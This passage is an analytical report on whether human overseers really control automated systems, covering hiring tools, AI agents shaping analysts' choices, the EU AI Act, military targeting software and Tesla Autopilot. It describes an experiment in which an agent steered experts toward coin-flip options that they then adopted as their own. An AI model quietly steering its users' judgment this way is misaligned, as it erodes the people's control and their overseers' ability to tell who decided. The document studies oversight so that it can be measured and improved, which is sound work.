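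The experiment has several limits. Participants were paid for picking good performers and were not told to prevent discrimination. The generic models were also more accurate than the fair ones in the researchers' checks (about 91 per cent against 85), so a participant who cared only about money had a reason to follow them. Real overseers may have a clearer duty to be fair, though in follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Participants also saw only a short table about each applicant and could not read a CV or ask questions, the ways they thought a person could improve on the software.

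The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. In the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's staff concluded that individual overseers are not enough. They recommended monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. They hoped the findings would inform the standards and guidelines for the AI Act.

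### Experts who adopted the agent's view

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a newer experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, found much stronger deference. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to work out from data whether an organisation should continue a policy. They had to make four decisions about method before giving a final recommendation, and each decision had two defensible options. A coin flip, which the analysts did not know about, determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

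They chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time on the four decisions about method, where 50 per cent would have meant the agent had no influence. These choices affected the conclusion. The researchers could predict 82 per cent of the final recommendations from the coin flips alone, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent's direct advice on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

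Most participants remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. But when asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

Both options were reasonable, so the study did not measure whether experts would catch a mistake. An analyst with no strong view may sensibly accept a colleague's suggestion. The concern is who ends up deciding, since people usually assume that the agent does the work while the expert makes the important choices, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) explains. If hundreds of analysts use the same agent, its preferences could settle the same question the same way for all of them.

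### Where reviewers helped

People do sometimes improve on the software. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers checking whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. Without AI, the reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. With its help, they were more accurate than the AI alone on most requirements. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some.

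One likely reason is that the reviewers could check each requirement separately. A recruiter cannot look up how well an applicant will perform, and the analysts' choices had no single right answer.

But a human overseer can miss the right answer even when there is one. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Each mammogram had a correct reading, though it was difficult to see, and when the AI's suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

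Employers can also change how the review works. Like Mitchell and colleagues, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) favours a manageable workload and asking reviewers for their own judgement, which they should give before they see the recommendation. It also lists three other measures:

- The software gives a range instead of a single score.
- Reviewers write down a reason when they agree, as well as when they disagree.
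- Someone audits a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

Giving a judgement first would probably have helped Anthropic's analysts, because they would have formed their own view before seeing the agent's argument for its choice. But it is also the slowest approach, since the reviewer does the whole job before using a tool meant to save time.

### Three kinds of human involvement

Article 14 accepts very different kinds of oversight. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) argues that both Article 14 and GDPR Article 22 oversimplify a person's role, and uses mathematics to distinguish three possible roles.

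One model of human oversight starts from the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. It is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here, the outside source is a person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The option to halt the machine does not count.

- **Trivial monitoring:** the machine asks no real questions. The person can let it finish or stop it, but cannot change its answer.
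- **Endpoint action:** the machine asks one real question at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- **Involved interaction:** the machine asks more than one real question, and each answer can affect what it does next.

In mathematical terms, trivial monitoring corresponds to a total function, which gives the same output whoever is watching. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the human answers a single question at the end. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the human answers as many questions as the task needs.

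Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner as an example. Under trivial monitoring, it shows the driver one route to accept or reject. Under endpoint action, it offers several and the driver picks one. Under involved interaction, the driver helps decide when to leave, how many stops to make and which roads to prefer.

A system that requires a person to approve each step can still involve only trivial monitoring. For example, if an employee can send or block a drafted email but not edit it, the employee decides whether it goes out, but the software writes every word. The stop button in Article 14 also requires no more than trivial monitoring. Overriding the output is closer to endpoint action if the overseer can replace it with a different decision.

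Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics leaves out human limits. A planner could ask the driver 20 yes-or-no questions, or let the driver choose from one list of every combination of answers. The result could be the same, but the list would have 1,048,576 entries.

They believe involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety. The person learns something about what the machine is doing from each question, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones. Trivial monitoring may be more vulnerable to automation bias, fatigue and reluctance to halt the process.

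However, they find an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system and assigning responsibility for it. Suppose an employer wrongly rejects an applicant. If the tool ranked the applicants and the recruiter could only accept the ranking or stop the process, the ranking fairly clearly caused the rejection, but nobody may be able to explain the ranking. If the recruiter and the tool narrowed the list together over 20 rounds, the record makes the rejection much easier to explain. But the rejection then results from both the recruiter's answers and the tool's calculations, and each can look reasonable by itself. A log would show who made each choice, but not necessarily which choice was to blame.

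Chiodo and colleagues also warn against making the overseer a scapegoat. A recruiter who can only click "proceed" has little influence over the ranking, even if the recruiter's name is on the decision.

### What the data protection supervisor recommends

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, and will also supervise their AI systems under the Act. Its 2025 paper calls oversight effective if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm. This definition is demanding because an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants would need to know what happened to the applicants as well as who checked the ranking. The paper does not offer a legal interpretation of Article 14.

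The EDPS warns deployers not to assume that a system will hand over unusual cases to a person unless its designers have built that in. A benefits system, for instance, should alert an official when someone's income records conflict with what they declared. The system should also show its confidence level and reasons, and the official needs enough time to act before the decision takes effect.

Overseers also need real authority. In 2020, the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised on the system but had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. Authority can also be weak in practice when an official is formally free to overrule the software but fears being blamed if it turns out to be right.

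If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) thinks the deployer should treat the system as if it made the decisions. This resembles the EU court's approach to credit scores, but it would apply as a precaution, before anyone complained.

### Could an inspector tell?

An inspector could check much of the provider's work directly by pressing the stop button, overriding a recommendation and reading the instructions. They should also check what happens after the override, because a machine could prompt a person for answers and then not use them, as Chiodo and colleagues point out.

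The deployer's compliance would be harder to check. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can show that someone has the job. Training records and a job description can add evidence of competence and authority, but a company could have all of these and still employ overseers who accept every output of the system.

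Logs would expose the worst cases of nominal review, such as a recruiter accepting 400 rankings in an hour. Less obvious cases are harder to judge because the usual signs of careful work can mislead. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often went against the AI, but their choices still became discriminatory. Anthropic's analysts gave sensible written reasons for their decisions, but most of those reasons came from the agent.

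An inspector could learn more by having independent experts recheck a sample. Suppose recruiters reviewed 1,000 recommendations, rejected 20 and accepted 980. The experts agree with all 20 rejections, then examine a random 98 of the accepted recommendations and find 8 that the recruiters should have rejected. That suggests about 80 bad recommendations among all 980, so the recruiters caught roughly 20 out of 100. The estimate is rough because the sample is small and experts disagree, but it reflects the actual level of control much better than a chart does. Planted errors would give a more direct figure, as they did for the testers who approved commands in Claude Code.

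The amended Act would make such an audit possible for some systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, with some exceptions, as well as systems within very large online platforms. It can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff, order access to a system and appoint outside experts. National authorities supervise most other systems. Inspectors would have to act fairly quickly, since deployers may delete logs after six months unless another law or an order requires them to keep the data.

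An inspector could distinguish real from nominal compliance in many cases, but only by testing the reviewers' decisions. Articles 14 and 26 do not require deployers to run such tests, and there is no legal threshold for the results. Catching 20 per cent of a system's errors might be unacceptable for a tool that rejects job applicants but tolerable for one that only decides whom to interview first. Forthcoming standards and guidelines could require deployers to measure this rate and justify it for each use.

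## Human judgment in military targeting

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the main rule on human control of weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a policy issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023. The directive does not require a "human in the loop" who approves each attack, although Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often speak as if it did.

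### Three categories of weapon

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons mainly by whether a human or the weapon selects the target after an operator activates it.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Common name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Depends on the weapon | Human in the loop |
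| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch, and stop an attack | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous | The weapon | Possibly nothing | Human out of the loop |

In the directive, an operator-supervised weapon is a type of autonomous weapon, because it can attack without further input even though someone is watching.

A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer the missile. The operator has to select the target, which can be a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not something as broad as a model of tank.

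It isn't always clear when an operator has selected a group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area and attack tanks one by one, some may never have belonged to the formation the commander approved. The directive does not settle whether the weapon is still semi-autonomous at that point.

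A weapon's category also depends on how people use it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. Operators apparently had more control than the marketing suggested. However, a commander might be able to remove that extra control by changing the orders, without changing the drone.

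The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, may have operated with less human control than its maker, STM, claims. STM says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya, without a data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes.

### What the directive requires

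The directive requires every weapon it covers, including fully autonomous ones, to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how the military uses the weapon.

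The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that human judgment in military targeting concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person can assess an area, decide to send the weapon there and then leave it to operate by itself.

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the phrase "human in the loop" was left out on purpose. He thinks it causes confusion because it can refer to two different people. An official who promises that there is always a human in the loop may mean the commander who authorised the mission, while the public may imagine someone looking at each target before the weapon fires. A separate 2022 policy does commit the United States to keeping a human in the loop for decisions about using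 nuclear weapons.

The directive does contain some specific requirements:

- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. Otherwise it must stop or ask for more input.
- The military must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
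- Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the military fields them.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target only objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

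Horowitz stresses that the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It also does not specify what share of targeting errors operators must catch. An operator could understand the controls, know how to switch the weapon off and still fail to notice that it was about to hit the wrong target.

### Judgment before launch

Defenders of the policy argue that people can exercise judgment before a weapon starts selecting targets. Horowitz's main example is the Phalanx, an automatic gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch on an automatic mode if more threats arrive than one person can handle.

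If ten missiles appeared 30 seconds away from a ship, an operator who had to approve every shot would have three seconds for each, and a wrong refusal could sink the ship. The operator's useful decision is then whether to turn on the defensive system's automatic mode at all. According to Horowitz, the Navy has used the Phalanx, an automated gun system that defends ships, safely for decades, including against missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, in the Red Sea.

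During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries mistakenly shot down a British plane and an American one. A veto can prevent such mistakes only if the operator has time to use it and a reason to doubt what the screen shows. If the software labels a friendly plane as an incoming missile and the operator has no other source of information, even an attentive operator may let the system fire.

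Horowitz also considers weapons that nobody can recall after launch. An air-to-air missile with AI targeting might fly into an area where the enemy is jamming communications, then search for a target and attack it. A commander would have authorised the use of force, and an operator would have launched the missile. Horowitz argues that the same is true of existing radar-guided missiles, and that the new one would differ only in having a more capable seeker.

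The argument is weaker when more can change between launch and attack. Suppose a missile takes two minutes to reach a stretch of open sea that contains only enemy warships. The commander's information is two minutes old when the missile hits, and few civilians could have arrived in that time. But if a drone spends six hours searching farmland, a family might drive into the area in the fifth hour. The commander exercised judgment in both cases, but the decision to launch the drone did not take the family's presence into account.

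Horowitz partly accepts this. He thinks autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and that showing software can recognise ships and planes is easier than showing it can decide whether a particular person is a combatant. He expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight and a narrow mission. The directive's limits on time and area also help, but the directive leaves commanders to set them.

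### Software that only proposes targets

The directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems". It covers a missile whose own software points out possible targets. But officers might instead use a separate program's list of buildings or people to send an aircraft with an ordinary bomb. That program can fall outside all three categories, because the bomb is a familiar weapon and the program does not fire anything. The law of war still applies to the attack.

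Just Security points out that it is unclear how the Pentagon's definitions classify AI that plans operations or advises commanders. The company Scale AI, for instance, promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents analyse incoming data and propose courses of action.

This gap matters because the categories depend on who selects the target. If an officer approves a name on a list, then under these categories a person has selected that target, even if the officer knew nothing about the name except that the software had put it there.

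### Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack. According to the report, officers used this time mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

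If this account is right, officers approved every target but could catch very few mistakes. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only whether the target is a man stops five wrongful attacks and approves the other 95. More time would not help unless the officer also looked at the evidence that the person was a militant. Twenty seconds could be enough for a final check if an analyst had already studied the case for hours, but Abraham's sources said the army did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence.

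The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence from different sources, and said that its analysts must independently check whether each target is legitimate under international law and the army's own rules.

The army and the officers disagree about what the software did. Their accounts of the review conflict less directly and could both be accurate, because the army described what its analysts must do and the officers described what they had done.

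The evidence is weaker than in the Cigna case. ProPublica calculated the average of 1.2 seconds per claim from company documents, whereas the 20 seconds is an officer's estimate of his own work. The officers are anonymous, so outsiders cannot question them or find out how typical they were. But anonymous officers may be the only people willing to describe a secret process, and several of them gave Abraham similar accounts. The army could provide better evidence by letting an independent investigator see how long officers spent on each target, what they opened and how many targets they rejected.

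### Project Maven in Syria and Somalia

The United States has used AI to help find targets through Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite images. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after protests. The data company Palantir then joined the project, and its Maven Smart System combines information from many sources on one screen.

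*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of the surveillance was focused there. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, known as Barakat. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press.

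The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

A person ordered this attack, so the stated level of human control could have been approve-each-step. But the software had already influenced the decision by drawing attention to a vehicle the commander might otherwise never have considered. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, as far as Shabibi's account shows, but the commander needed to know who was inside.

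Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Manson reports that Maven arrived in December 2017. He found that civilian harm increased after the US introduced AI to its targeting, and saw no evidence that the AI had reduced it. These findings are relevant to the common argument that better information will make strikes more precise.

However, the increase does not show that Maven caused the harm. The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and that change alone could have increased civilian harm. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time. Somalia may therefore be a poor guide to how the software performs under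 stricter rules.

A better test would compare similar strikes under the same rules, with and without Maven. It would also need reliable counts of civilian deaths, and the military and outside monitors often disagree about how many civilians died.

### The war with Iran

AI has also been used in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Just Security describes it as automating or advising on steps before and after someone aims and fires a weapon. An assurance that a person approves every strike covers only one of those steps. The public cannot learn from it who first proposed the target, how old the information was or whether the person could check it.

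These details matter in the debate over a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The use of AI elsewhere in the war does not establish that AI selected the school, and a human decision to attack would not rule out an important role for AI. Several different failures could lead to such a strike:

- Software wrongly identifies a school as a military building.
- An old database lists the building as military, and software copies the entry into a list of targets.
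- Analysts make the same mistake using the same database, with no AI involved.
- The target is correct, but the weapon misses it.

An approving officer might see the same thing in the first three cases, a building with a military label. To find out what part AI played, an investigator would need the target's history, including who or what proposed it, when someone last checked what the building was used for, and what the officer saw before approving the attack.

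AI could also contribute to errors indirectly. If software doubles the number of proposed targets and the military does not add reviewers, each target gets half as much review time on average. Reviewers might then miss a mistake that no AI produced, such as one in an old database.

### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

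Anthropic was reportedly willing to change some of its conditions but refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but objected that current AI models "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was concerned that Anthropic might try to limit how the military used its models.

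The dispute then moved quickly:

- 27 February: President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it.
- 9 March: Anthropic challenged the measures in two federal courts.
- 26 March: a district court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction.
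- 8 April: the federal appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for a stay, which the Congressional Research Service describes as undoing the injunction.

Neither court's order was a final ruling on whether the government had acted lawfully. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon.

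The two sides were therefore arguing largely about what the Pentagon might do later. "Any lawful use" offers little assurance that a person will approve each attack, because the directive already permits weapons that select their own targets. Anthropic's condition would have barred its models from those weapons. But the company says the military uses its models for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Its ban on fully autonomous weapons would not necessarily prevent Claude from helping to propose targets that an officer then approves.

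### New rules in Washington

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September. Just Security recommended a limited update to clarify what counts as a specific target group and how the rules apply to AI that advises commanders.

Congress was meanwhile working on the annual defence bill for 2027. The draft that a Senate committee approved on 10 June would turn the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add some detail. Liang reports that it would require:

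- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control
- records of the data and logic that the system used to select targets
- a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- a ban on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on "ultimate human responsibility" to a draft defense bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe it as an effort to keep people in charge of lethal force in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The same draft encouraged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

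The records could be the most useful addition. After a strike like the one in Barisha, an investigator could see what the software had detected and why it had flagged the vehicle. Liang does not list a minimum review time or catch rate among the requirements, so the records would need to cover the officers' decisions as well as the software's output. The draft would also rely heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

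The House version told the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but left more of the details to the department. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) welcomed the attention from Congress but argued that important gaps in civilian protection remained.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December but did not state in its announcement what had happened to the clauses on human judgment. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that the bill sets no limits on the war with Iran.

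The Pentagon is also preparing to use more autonomous systems. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set deadlines for planning it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has considered draft text, and the United Nations set a goal of agreeing on a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security reported that countries had made modest progress but not achieved the main goals, partly because they could not agree on a definition.

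The definition of an autonomous weapon affects which weapons a treaty would cover. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, can find and destroy enemy radar by itself and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition. A ban using that definition might cover weapons that armies have owned for 30 years. A narrower definition could exempt so many weapons that the ban would have little effect. Either way, a treaty on weapons might not cover a system like Lavender.

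### Should there be a minimum level of control?

Many critics want the rules to set a minimum level of human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, calls for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Critics worry that "appropriate" judgment could mean almost anything, since the military decides what is appropriate and usually keeps the evidence secret.

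The US government has consistently opposed that phrase. Horowitz argues that it implies a degree of supervision that people do not have over many existing guided weapons, let alone unguided ones such as artillery shells, which nobody can call back once fired. He also worries that officers who wrongly believe the directive requires a human in the loop will hesitate to adopt useful weapons, especially for a war in the Pacific, where the enemy may cut communications.

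Human approval of each shot would be a poor minimum standard to apply to every weapon. It would make the Phalanx useless against a large attack, and Lavender's reviewers could have met it by spending 20 seconds on each target. But the need for speed in missile defence does not justify quick approval of planned strikes. A ship's crew has only seconds because a missile is approaching, while an officer reviewing a list of suspected militants often has only seconds because the army wants to attack many of them. The army can slow down or assign more reviewers, although a target may sometimes escape as a result.

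A workable minimum standard of human control would depend on the type of attack. For an automatic defence against missiles, it could limit where, for how long and against what kinds of object the weapon may operate, and require a way to switch it off. For a planned strike on a person or building, it could require that an officer examine evidence other than the software's recommendation and have the authority to reject the target without penalty.

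Such a rule would still need testing. During exercises, the military could add known schools, clinics and friendly vehicles to the lists of proposed targets and count how many the officers reject. To test judgment before launch, it could give commanders missions in which civilians are likely to enter the area and record how often the commanders shorten the search or refuse to launch the weapon. The military could keep the detailed results from the public but show them to legislators or an independent inspector.

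## Tesla drivers supervising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

A Tesla driver can take over from the car's software at any moment, but it is difficult to notice in time that this is necessary. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) can also change lanes and obey traffic signals. Tesla classes both as SAE Level 2 driver-assistance systems, so the driver must supervise them throughout.

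The stated level of human control is therefore stop-at-any-time. But Tesla also advertised its cars in ways that suggested nobody had to supervise them.

### Two descriptions of the same car

From May 2021, Tesla's website used the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' press release *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The department found that cars with these features could not drive themselves when the advertisements ran, and still could not in December 2025.

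Tesla gave regulators a different description. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the driver "is the operator of the vehicle" whenever Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, is on. The driver must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, watch the road and intervene as needed.

Both statements can be literally true, since "designed to be able to" can describe a goal the software has not yet reached. A buyer could easily miss that distinction. Defenders of the name "Autopilot" point out that an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot to monitor it, but pilots train for that job, unlike most car buyers.

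In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote that the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control and may invite people to trust the system too much. Other carmakers generally use words such as "assist" or "team".

Tesla now calls the more advanced system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but its chief executive, Elon Musk, has continued to suggest that drivers can pay less attention. EVMagz reported that he said an update to the system allowed texting in some driving situations. Most US states ban texting while driving, and Tesla's rules require drivers to pay full attention.

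### Checking attention and taking over

A car cannot measure attention directly, so Tesla infers it from indirect signs. A sensor in the steering system detects the slight turning force of the driver's hands, and newer cars also have a cabin camera that tracks where the driver is looking. If these signs are missing, the car shows a warning and then sounds an alarm. A driver who keeps ignoring the warnings loses the feature for the rest of the trip, and repeat offenders can lose it for longer.

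A driver can easily pass the steering sensor's check without watching the road, by resting one hand on the wheel while reading a phone. The sensor can also repeatedly warn an attentive driver whose grip is too light. A camera is a better test of attention, but dark glasses, a hat or poor light can make the eyes hard to see, and a driver may look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

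The driver can take over by braking, steering, accelerating or using a control such as the stalk beside the wheel. Braking switches the system off. Pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster, and the system will not brake while the driver is pressing the pedal. In the cars that NHTSA studied, turning the wheel firmly enough switched off Autosteer but could leave the cruise control running.

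That last arrangement confused some drivers. NHTSA examined 55 crashes in which the driver appeared to have switched off the automated steering without realising it, while the cruise control held the car's speed. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds later. The driver may have believed that the car was still steering and so left it unsteered for those few seconds.

Autopilot also resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering by hand, and drivers had to switch the feature back on after making a correction. The other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested paused lane-keeping while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Small steering corrections are the kind of meaningful task that helps a person stay alert.

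### Hazards that drivers could have seen

NHTSA investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024, beginning with Teslas that hit stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside 489 because, for example, it lacked data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot had been off. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

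- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on wet tarmac.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the steering.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to estimate how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

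| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

The driver therefore had at least five seconds to react in more than half of these crashes. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 440 feet in that time. In a separate count of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked only in the last second, and 78 per cent did not steer or steered only in the last second.

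One Tesla driver hit a tractor-trailer that was turning across a Virginia highway in July 2023. Another hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen each hazard in time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks before they crashed, which shows that the checks could count a driver as supervising when they were not. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with a system that did so much of the driving.

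These figures do not measure the share of dangerous mistakes that drivers catch, because investigators studied crashes, and a driver who brakes in time usually doesn't crash. If drivers corrected 990 of 1,000 dangerous mistakes, investigators would see only the other ten, and nearly all of the drivers in those ten cases would look inattentive. Estimating the catch rate would require a count of the mistakes drivers corrected, which Tesla is best placed to collect.

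The data show that most of these drivers had several seconds to react and a clear view of the hazard but were not paying attention, so lack of time was not the main cause of the failures. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, had about a second for each claim.

### The recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. Tesla accepted in its recall report that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation.

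Tesla sent the fix remotely as a software update. Depending on the car's hardware, the update made visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer easier to switch on and off, added checks away from highways and near traffic lights, and suspended Autosteer use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as having received the software update by January 2026, almost 99 per cent of those recalled. That figure does not show whether their drivers became more attentive.

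Within months, NHTSA opened a new investigation, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the fix worked, after identifying 20 crashes in updated cars. The agency also noted Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. Drivers annoyed by the stricter arrangement could therefore undo it, and those most likely to do so may be the ones who most need the reminders.

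In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA could not identify a difference between the old and new software in when warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This result is limited evidence about cars with a working camera. But some of the recalled cars were built before Tesla fitted cabin cameras, and in others a driver can cover the lens.

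### Drivers who appear to be asleep

In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transport secretary to act on videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News had found 43 such videos, including 17 from 2026. Krishnamoorthi also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how Tesla's safeguards work when something blocks the cabin camera, or when drivers use sunglasses or hats to defeat it.

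Forty-three videos cannot show how often Tesla drivers fall asleep, because passers-by film only a few of the millions of Teslas on the road and some of the drivers may have been pretending. People also fall asleep in ordinary cars, but an ordinary car soon drifts out of its lane, while a Tesla can carry a sleeping driver for miles without anything visibly going wrong. If the videos are genuine, the drivers had no actual control while they slept, and the attention check had not yet restored it.

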